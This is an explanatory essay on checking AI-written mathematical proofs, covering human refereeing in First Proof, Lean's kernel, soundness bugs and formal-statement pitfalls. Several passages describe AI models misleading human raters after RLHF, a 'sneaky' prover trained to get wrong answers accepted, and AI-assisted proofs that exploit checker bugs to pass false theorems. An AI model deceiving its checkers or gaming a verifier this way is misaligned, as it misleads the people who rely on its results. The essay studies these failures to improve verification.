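AI companies have often trained language models to produce answers that human raters like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects people's ability to spot mistakes. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem was correct. After the training, they approved more of the answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming, although nobody had intended to make the models deceptive.

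Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for the opposite effect the same year, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. On school arithmetic problems, they found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its working harder to follow. They then trained a small model to judge solutions, and rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the small model accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that it accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Models trained this way solved fewer problems than models trained only for correctness.

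Both experiments used models much weaker than those of 2026, and their readers had only minutes to check fairly simple material. But however difficult the task, training a model to win a fallible reader's approval also rewards the mistakes that the reader tends to miss. The sneaky prover shows that a clear style can hide errors as well as expose them.

### What expert referees found in First Proof

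The best recent evidence about experts comes from First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in *First Proof*. They had already answered the questions but had not shared the answers, which they encrypted. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system, and there was no formal grading. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

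OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions. The company said in one statement that five of the model's attempts had a high chance of being correct, and in another that six did. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the solutions they received "nearly impossible to vet".

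*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected 39 solutions of up to 12 pages from four AI systems on ten new problems. Thirty specialists graded the solutions at a two-day meeting without knowing which system had written which. The organisers modelled the process on a journal's, with two or three referees for each solution and an editorial board that combined their reports into one verdict. To separate minor from major revisions, they asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the fault without a further check.

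| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic complaints | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Correct apart from citations or easily repaired faults | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

More than half the solutions therefore failed. A few were presented as incomplete, but others were presented as full proofs. The referees repeatedly noticed meticulous detail in the routine steps and much less in the hard ones, which were sometimes covered by a phrase such as "standard arguments". This can mislead a reader who judges a proof by how careful it looks, because the careful passages are the ones least likely to matter.

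Larry Guth set a geometry problem, and one solution deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper of his. The deduction was valid, but the paper contains no such theorem, and the one cited was almost exactly the claim the solution was supposed to prove. Anyone could discover this by looking up the reference, even if they couldn't solve the problem.

Another error, in a solution to a probability theory problem, was much harder to see. The solution needed a property to hold from every starting point, but it cited a result that gives the property only for almost every starting point, meaning that exceptions may exist but have probability zero. This step was labelled the key point in the solution. All three referees rejected the solution, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake.

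The referees mostly agreed. In the editors' summaries, no referee accepts a proof as correct when another rejects it. When they disagreed, it was about how serious a fault was. For one solution about matroids, which are an abstract version of independence, they debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. They had noticed that it relied on a "fact" that its citations did not support. They thought the fact was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they had only some ideas for a proof.

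Readers who agree that a proof is correct may all have missed the same error, particularly if they have similar training. The conditions were also favourable, because specialists read short solutions to problems that someone had already solved in eight pages or fewer, and they could compare the machine's argument with a human one. Even so, one of them found a correct solution "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Specialists would have no human solution to compare with a machine's proof of a claim that none of them had been able to prove.

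By the third batch, in October, the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers graded five systems, and that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The reviewers scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to several models, solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model used on its own, solved seven, and a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none.

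The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. An Anthropic system called Siege withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring penalizes systems for the effort readers spend on wrong proofs, and warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Even in October, a reader who accepted every solution from GPT-6 Astra would have accepted a wrong one about three times in ten. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative marks for their writing.

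### Graders that are machines

Expert time is scarce, so one option is to have another AI model look for the errors, but early results were poor. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues asked models to grade machine-written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which human experts had also graded. The models gave credit for unjustified reasoning and inflated the scores by a factor of up to twenty.

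To measure how many errors a grader misses, researchers need a list of the actual errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes its list from First Proof's referee reports and scores AI graders on whether they find the same errors. The graders are barred from the First Proof website so they can't look up the reports. The test assumes that the referees caught every error, so a grader that found a genuine error they had missed would apparently lose marks.

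A test in theoretical physics suggests that possibility is not far-fetched. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) describes 50 unpublished problems, each with a checkable answer, that physicists contributed to a test organised by Suvrat Raju. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have solved almost 90% of them. To learn where it had gone wrong, the researchers gave it the human answers for comparison, and it identified subtle mistakes in some of them. After a review, they raised its score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now uses the model to check one of his old papers every day and says it comments on nearly all of them.

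These errors were in calculations rather than proofs, but errors in proofs can be found the same way. An expert overlooked a mistake in his own work but could recognise it once a machine showed him where to look. As with flaws in software, though, a reader can check a specific objection but not a claim that no errors remain.

### Persuasion

A machine that explains its proof in conversation can also argue that the proof is correct. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compares AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

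The study measured how far written conversations could change people's minds, and it draws conclusions for political communication. It did not test whether people could tell a valid argument from an invalid one, so it does not show that an AI system could persuade a mathematician to accept a false theorem. A mathematician can ask for a missing step and refuse to continue without it, but a voter deciding how much to tax fuel has no such procedure.

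The AI systems probably had an advantage because they could produce much more information, much faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This explanation is more relevant to proofs, because the reader of a long proof also faces more detail than they have time to check. First Proof's 12-page limit removes some of this pressure, but an author may have no shorter version of a long proof.

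### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough. The advisory group of mathematicians it consulted did not endorse the findings.

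Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's repository of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts came with a formal proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's later article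 credits outside experts.

People had read few of the 722 manuscripts closely, so the fact that only three were withdrawn doesn't show that the error rate is low. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

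Many readers could not get far enough to look for errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". She asked ChatGPT about the results, and its reply described at least one of the prominent ones as a serious hallucination. A reader who cannot follow the manuscript has no good way to tell which model is right.

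First Proof needed 30 specialists for two days to referee 39 short solutions. At that rate, reading the remaining 719 manuscripts properly would take about 550 specialists two days, and this is probably an underestimate. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) reports that Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. They were working as fast as they could, in their own subject. Kogler learned that OpenAI had published a proof of the same conjecture.

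Later that month OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct. Hales's proof had less than a quarter as many pages of text, and twelve referees could not finish checking it in four years.

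## What a proof assistant checks and what it takes on trust

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. It doesn't tire or skim as referees do, and it checks the last line of a long proof as strictly as the first. But the software and the computer it runs on can both have faults. In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean accepted an incorrect disproof of a famous conjecture.

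### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then so are q and p.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem. Given any two propositions p and q and a proof h of "p and q", the claim is "q and p". The other lines are tactics, which are commands for building a proof. The first tactic splits the claim into q and p, and the others prove q from the second part of h and p from the first. Lean handles the file as follows.

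1. It reads the text and works out what each symbol means, using the definitions and notation in the file and in the libraries the file imports.
2. It runs the tactics, which produce a formal proof with every detail filled in. Here the result is `And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)`. Lean's users call these first two steps elaboration.
3. It passes this proof to the kernel, the small part of Lean that alone decides whether to accept it.
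4. On request, it lists every axiom that the theorem and the results behind it depend on. This theorem depends on none.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out types. Since h is a proof of "p and q", `And.right p q h` is a proof of q and `And.left p q h` is a proof of p. The rule `And.intro q p` takes a proof of q followed by a proof of p and gives a proof of "q and p", which is the statement of the theorem. If a faulty tactic had swapped the two proofs, the rule would have received a proof of p in place of a proof of q, and the kernel would have rejected the result.

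Some tactics search through thousands of earlier theorems. These tactics may contain mistakes, but according to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, the mistakes do not threaten soundness because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. The logician Mario Carneiro pointed out, in a discussion recorded under Srinivas and Carneiro (2024), that elaboration also has its own type checker, essentially independent of the kernel's. An ordinary mistake is therefore accepted only if both checkers miss it.

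### Why the source of a proof does not matter

Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on the first proof assistant, Automath, in 1967. A proof assistant meets what later researchers called the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small separate program can check. People who distrust the assistant can then read that program, or write their own.

Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, instead treats theorems as a protected kind of data that only a few functions can create, one for each rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic may call these functions in any order, but the programming language stops it from making a theorem in any other way. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design, and HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

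An LCF-style system usually discards the steps of a proof once it has created the theorem, so a sceptic who wants to check it again must rerun the whole development in the same software. Lean and Rocq keep the full proof, which other programs can check later. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university teaching text, warns that neither design is automatically sound, since one wrong rule in the trusted part is enough to make the system unsound.

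With either design, a person can ignore how a proof was found and who or what found it, as Cole's audience could when it checked his factors. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about a step in a compiler. Anthropic's Claude wrote the proof, about 7,800 lines of Rocq, in roughly four days. The post's author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. The author guided the model but wrote none of the new proof, and argues that a user has to trust only the statement and the proof checker.

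### What is left to trust

A correctly implemented checker can still accept proofs of false statements if its logic is unsound. Carneiro showed in 2019 that the logic of Lean 3, the previous version, is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any proof of such a logic's consistency must rely on some assumption from outside it. Experts have designed inconsistent logics before. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, in 1971, included a type of all types, which Jean-Yves Girard showed led to a contradiction.

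Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. An author can declare others, and could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line by first declaring it as an axiom. The list of axioms a proof depends on would show this, along with any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof.

For some proofs, a reader must also trust the compiler, which translates Lean programs into instructions for the processor. The kernel can do calculations itself, but slowly. Native evaluation is faster because it compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, exploited a case where the two methods gave different results. When a program asked for one byte of text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave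 an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could then prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The editor showed its usual blue ticks beside this proof, although the list of axioms included an extra one for the native evaluation. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report. Independent checkers cannot confirm such proofs because they do not have Lean's compiler.

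The kernel is also a compiled program. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles a computer's login program, and copies this behavior into any new compiler it compiles. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so reading the source won't reveal it. Such a compiler could also make a kernel accept one particular false theorem. Checking a proof with two kernels written in different languages and built with different compilers gives much better protection, since the attacker would have to corrupt both.

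In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) extend the worry to the hardware, citing the 1994 Pentium processor, which got some divisions wrong. A random hardware fault is unlikely to make a proof assistant accept a bad proof, and even less likely to do so again on a different make of processor.

A person can also misread what the kernel has accepted. In "How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof", written in the 1990s, Robert Pollack separated the question of whether a file really contains a formal proof from the question of what that proof is a proof of. Lean lets authors define their own notation. If a file redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication, Lean would display a perfectly valid proof that 3 + 3 = 9. A reader can guard against this by displaying the statement without any special notation, or by writing the statement herself. (She can still write the wrong statement.)

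Finally, Lean can accept a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked. It has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's checking, and a program running inside Lean can add a theorem to the list of accepted results without submitting a proof. In a discussion of this second route (Wieser, Irving and Renshaw, 2023), Eric Wieser suggested that Lean allows it for speed, since Lean can then reload a library without rechecking it all. A participant in the same discussion described the remedy, which is to send every stored proof through the kernel again without running any of the author's programs.

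### Lean's recommended checks

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes four checks of increasing strength and says that how strong a check is needed depends on whether the proof's author might be trying to mislead. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

| Check | What it adds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the blue double tick | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | An earlier result may be unfinished or rest on a false axiom |
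| List the axioms | Finds unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere behind the theorem | A program may have added theorems without proofs |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Finds theorems added that way | Hostile code may attack the computer or change how the statement reads |
| Run the tool comparator with an independent kernel | Keeps hostile code away from the check, and catches a bug in only one kernel | The kernels may fail together, the isolation may fail, or the statement may be wrong |

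To use comparator, the reader writes the statement in her own file and lists the axioms she allows. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly her statement. The independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It is optional and is switched off in Lean's published sample settings for comparator.

### Soundness bugs

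Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. In 2013 Maxime Dénès and Daniel Schepler noticed that the rules for recursive definitions, combined with the common axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, led to a contradiction. Two years later Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found that a fast evaluator in the kernel confused different cases of a definition when there were more than about 256, and they used this to prove a falsehood. Also in 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle let users define a constant indirectly in terms of itself, through a new type, and they derived a contradiction from this.

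Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's kernel is more elaborate, and people found a series of bugs in it in the summer of 2026. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program alongside the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. A more serious bug became known within days.

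The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof that contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs.

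The bug in Lean concerned definitions of new types. When a definition placed one type inside another, the kernel rewrote it in a simpler form. This removed any part that the inner type didn't use, so the kernel never checked that part. An author could put a meaningless expression there and then prove a contradiction. Lean's front end does check that part, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel.

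Nanoda also checked that position, but it did not verify the type named in an expression that extracts one component from a larger object. The hidden expression in Kumar's proof was of this kind, so the old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed this fault a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

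On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. According to *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), comparator had been vulnerable, and users should update nanoda as well.

The developers then examined the kernel more closely. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five repaired soundness bugs, two of which could have affected people who used comparator without a second kernel. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes another proof of a contradiction, which the official kernel in the August release still accepted but other kernels rejected.

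These bugs do not seem to have invalidated any published theorem. An honest author has almost no reason to write the strange definitions that trigger them. When a project moves to a repaired version, the new kernel also rechecks its library and would reject any proof that depended on the bug. These facts are reassuring about the libraries people wrote over the past few decades, but less so about new proofs from a system that tries thousands of variations until one passes. AI systems also help find the bugs, as Hulin's case and Trail of Bits' discovery show, so acceptance by last year's kernel is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than acceptance by today's.

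Lawrence Paulson, who wrote Isabelle, declines to gloat over the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and he says another could turn up tomorrow. Kernel size does matter here, though. Isabelle's main logic has no built-in rule for the kind of types Kumar's proof exploited. Code outside the kernel constructs those types from simpler rules, and a mistake in that code would make a definition fail but would not make a false theorem provable.

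### Proving that a checker is correct

Testing is a weak defence against soundness bugs. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro observes that these bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought to test. The other defences he names are independently reimplementing the kernel and proving it correct.

Carneiro's own program, Lean4Lean, is a second kernel written in Lean itself, and he has begun proving it correct. He modelled its treatment of new types on the official kernel's, so the two are not fully independent. According to de Moura, Lean4Lean had the same bug, a missing check, that the Collatz disproof exploited. A finished proof of Lean4Lean's soundness would have had to deal with that omission.

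Other projects have gone further. MetaRocq includes a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic and a proof, written in Rocq, that the checker follows that logic's rules. The proof has to assume that all calculations in the logic end, because proving this would also prove Rocq consistent, which Rocq cannot do for itself. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light, in 2022. Its correctness proof extends to the instructions the processor runs, so users still have to trust the processor but not the compiler.

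One objection is that the second proof assistant, which had to check those proofs, also needs checking. *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) starts from a checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most basic proof steps and is simple enough for people to review by reading its program. Each later level accepts new kinds of step that make proofs shorter. Before anyone relies on a new level, the levels below it check a proof that the new level accepts only what Level 1 could prove. The process reaches Level 11, a simplified version of an established theorem prover.

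### A proof of 200 terabytes

These methods have already handled a certificate far too long for anyone to read. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be, and the three mathematicians gave a colouring that anyone with a computer can check against the list of triples. The proof for 7,825 has to exclude all of the roughly 10^2355 possible colourings.

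They wrote the problem as a logical formula with two conditions for each of 9,472 triples, that the three numbers are not all red and that they are not all blue. They split it into about a million cases, and a program searched each one and recorded its deductions. A typical line of the record combines several conditions to rule out a combination of colours. For example, 3 and 4 cannot be red while 12 and 13 are blue, because the triple 3, 4, 5 would force 5 to be blue and the triple 5, 12, 13 would force it to be red. To check the line, a program assumes the combination and follows the forced colours until they conflict. The last line of the record rules out every colouring.

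The full record took up about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia report that replaying it takes about two days on a modern computing cluster. A person reading twenty characters a second for eight hours a day would need about 950,000 years to read it.

Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct in Rocq. This showed that the formula has no solution, but the formula could still have misstated the question about colourings. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp therefore also proved in Rocq that the formula represents the question correctly and that the million cases cover every possibility.

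A certificate's size is therefore not in itself an obstacle. In 2017 Heule solved a similar problem about colouring whole numbers with a two-petabyte certificate, ten times as long, and a verified checker confirmed that too. Nobody has to trust the complicated, highly tuned programs that searched for these proofs.

### How much does another checker add?

Suppose that somebody submits a wrong proof, and that each of three checkers would miss the error once in 1,000 cases. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

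1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Now suppose that there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that all three share, such as a misunderstanding of the logic that their developers took from the same document. The chance of accepting the wrong proof becomes

1/10,000 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000100001.

That is about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault. A fourth independent checker would reduce the risk that all the checkers fail independently to 1 in a trillion, but the total would barely change. Halving the chance of a shared fault would halve the total.

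These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often kernels miss errors. They give the chance that the checkers accept a wrong proof, which is different from the chance that an accepted proof is wrong. If one in ten submitted proofs were wrong and the checkers accepted all the correct ones, about one accepted proof in 90,000 would be wrong.

The Lean bugs of 2026 show two ways an invalid proof could pass two checkers. Lean4Lean and the official kernel had the same fault because one was partly a copy of the other. Nanoda's fault was unrelated to Lean's, but Kumar's proof combined them. Multiplying the checkers' probabilities of missing an error makes sense when errors occur by chance, but not when a prover can search for an error that each checker will miss. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) is right that a bug in one version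 of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, but this gives less protection against a prover that has studied both.

Even so, the disproof had to exploit a separate weakness in each program, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. A second kernel makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, particularly if its developers have not borrowed code from the first.

### The case against relying on proof assistants

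The best-known recent case for caution is "Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs", a January 2026 essay by Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who both work on formal methods. In the essay, which includes a section headed *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, they argue that people designed proof assistants to catch honest mistakes. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to find whatever the proof assistant fails to check.

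Dougherty and von Hippel obtain a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 in the proof assistant ACL2 by using a command that lets users vouch for their own code. A careful colleague would notice the command and read the code around it, but they think one should not expect AI systems to behave like careful colleagues. They also point to Agda, another proof assistant, whose developers keep a public list of ways to prove a contradiction in it. The list had 74 closed entries and 9 open ones when Dougherty and von Hippel wrote. They could not yet think of a case in which such a bug had encouraged a person or model in a false belief, but they expected cases to become more likely, and the Collatz disproof appeared six months later.

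One reader replied that Lean is weak against hostile proofs because of a lack of effort so far, not a fundamental difficulty. This reader writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible and checks AI-written files for code that changes how Lean interprets those statements. The reader later pointed to comparator, which automates some of this. Von Hippel and Dougherty see better-protected kernels as part of the solution and are working in this area.

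The reply seems right in principle, because a correct kernel for a consistent logic accepts no proof of a contradiction, however clever the prover. The software fell well short of that ideal in the Collatz case, since comparator existed by then and was affected too. But within three days of Kumar publishing his file, Gopinathan had isolated the fault in a short example that anyone could run. By comparison, Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept that his theorem with Kapranov was false.

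Yu and Jia raise a more general objection, that trusting a proof means trusting the checker, then the compiler, then a processor nobody can fully inspect. This is true, but it also applies to anyone who uses a computer to multiply Cole's factors. An accidental fault is very unlikely to make a false proof pass on several different machines and programs. The chance that a deliberate fault will do so depends on how much of the system the prover can influence, which is a reason not to let an AI system write the checker, run it and report the result.

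A blog post titled *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants*, which summarises a conversation with Claude, calls the formal verification of mathematics "pseudoscientific snake oil". Some of its evidence is wrong. For example, it claims that nobody has replaced Lean 3's external checkers, but nanoda and Lean4Lean both do that job. Its better argument is that referees and authors stake their reputations on a proof and can explain a step when somebody questions it, whereas a program can do neither. But Hales's referees also had reputations at stake, and they could not finish checking his proof. The person who publishes a formal proof and the people who maintain the kernel can also be held to account.

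Paulson suggests combining the two kinds of checking by writing formal proofs that people can also read, so that a mathematician can inspect a particular proof without relying on the software. He makes the suggestion in an undated exchange on Isabelle's mailing list with Makarius Wenzel, who leads Isabelle's development and asks for an independent checker in another programming language. Readable proofs would protect against a bug shared by every kernel, because a person following the Collatz disproof would look for the number that never reaches 1 and fail to find it. This kind of reading works for proofs of a few hundred lines, and perhaps for the main steps of a longer proof if its author has organised it well.

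## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

When a kernel accepts a proof, it confirms the statement in the file, as the file and its libraries define it. A person still has to judge whether that is the claim they had in mind. The two can differ even in simple arithmetic. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```
theorem first (n : ℕ) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega

theorem second (n : ℕ) : (n : ℤ) - (n + 1) = -1 := by omega
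```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), ℤ for the integers, which include the negative numbers, and `omega` is a tactic for simple arithmetic. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so any result that would be negative, such as 3 − 4, is defined as 0. The first theorem is correct under that definition, but someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way would think Lean had proved something false.

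The same convention can spoil a conjecture. "If a − b = 0, then a = b" is true of the integers but false of Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 = 0. If a conjecture written in Lean contains a subtraction like this, a machine might use the convention to disprove it. The disproof would be valid but irrelevant to the intended question.

### The definitions behind a short statement

A formal statement of a research problem may fill only a page, but every word in it is defined in terms of other definitions. A claim about moving fluids needs real numbers, three-dimensional space, derivatives and integrals. Most of these come from Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and some have conventions like the one for subtraction. For example, Mathlib sets the derivative of a function to zero at any point where the function has no derivative. A function so jagged that it has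 no derivative anywhere therefore satisfies the formal equation f′ = 0, although it is not constant. So a formal statement about a differential equation must separately require that the solution has the derivatives in the equation.

A shared library reduces the number of definitions a reader has to check. For example, mathematicians have proved many standard theorems about Mathlib's derivative, and a serious mistake in its definition would probably have made some of those theorems impossible to prove. The reader can therefore concentrate on the definitions an author has added. If the reader writes the statement herself and uses the tool comparator to check that the submitted proof proves it, she can also ignore every definition that occurs only in the proof.

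Someone checking a formal statement can test a new definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it, such as that a fluid at rest with no force on it satisfies the equations of motion. Two people can also write the statement independently and use Lean to check a proof that their versions are equivalent. This catches a mistake that only one of them made, but not a misunderstanding they share.

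In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan commented on the Lean community's chat about a public Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem that somebody claimed to have solved. He thought the formal statement was wrong, and pointed to a quantity T in its definition of a solution, apparently the time up to which the solution exists. T was a real number and therefore finite, whereas the official problem concerns solutions that exist for all time. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, labels its versions of two of the problems incomplete and not valid targets for a proof.

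### Four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, including the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Under the official description, a solution must prove any one of four statements.

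| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every suitable smooth start leads to a smooth solution that lasts for ever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | As for A |
| C | All of space | Any suitable smooth force | For some start and some force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any suitable smooth force | For some start and some force, no smooth solution lasts for ever |

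A and C could both be true, because C allows a force and A does not. According to Scientific American, most experts write the problem without the force, assuming that it doesn't affect whether blow-up occurs. A proof of C would therefore meet the official terms but might not answer the question that most people in the field were asking.

### OpenAI's proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account of how its system found the proof. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents, divided into groups. Each agent could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in its group. Some groups tried to prove A or B, and others C or D.

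Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It also shared useful ideas among the groups. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. OpenAI published a 166-page paper with the Lean library and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

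The main theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that, for every positive viscosity, there are a flow and a force with these properties:

- The fluid starts at rest.
- The force is smooth, and is zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded period of time.
- The fluid's kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.
- Its greatest speed grows without limit as the time approaches 1.

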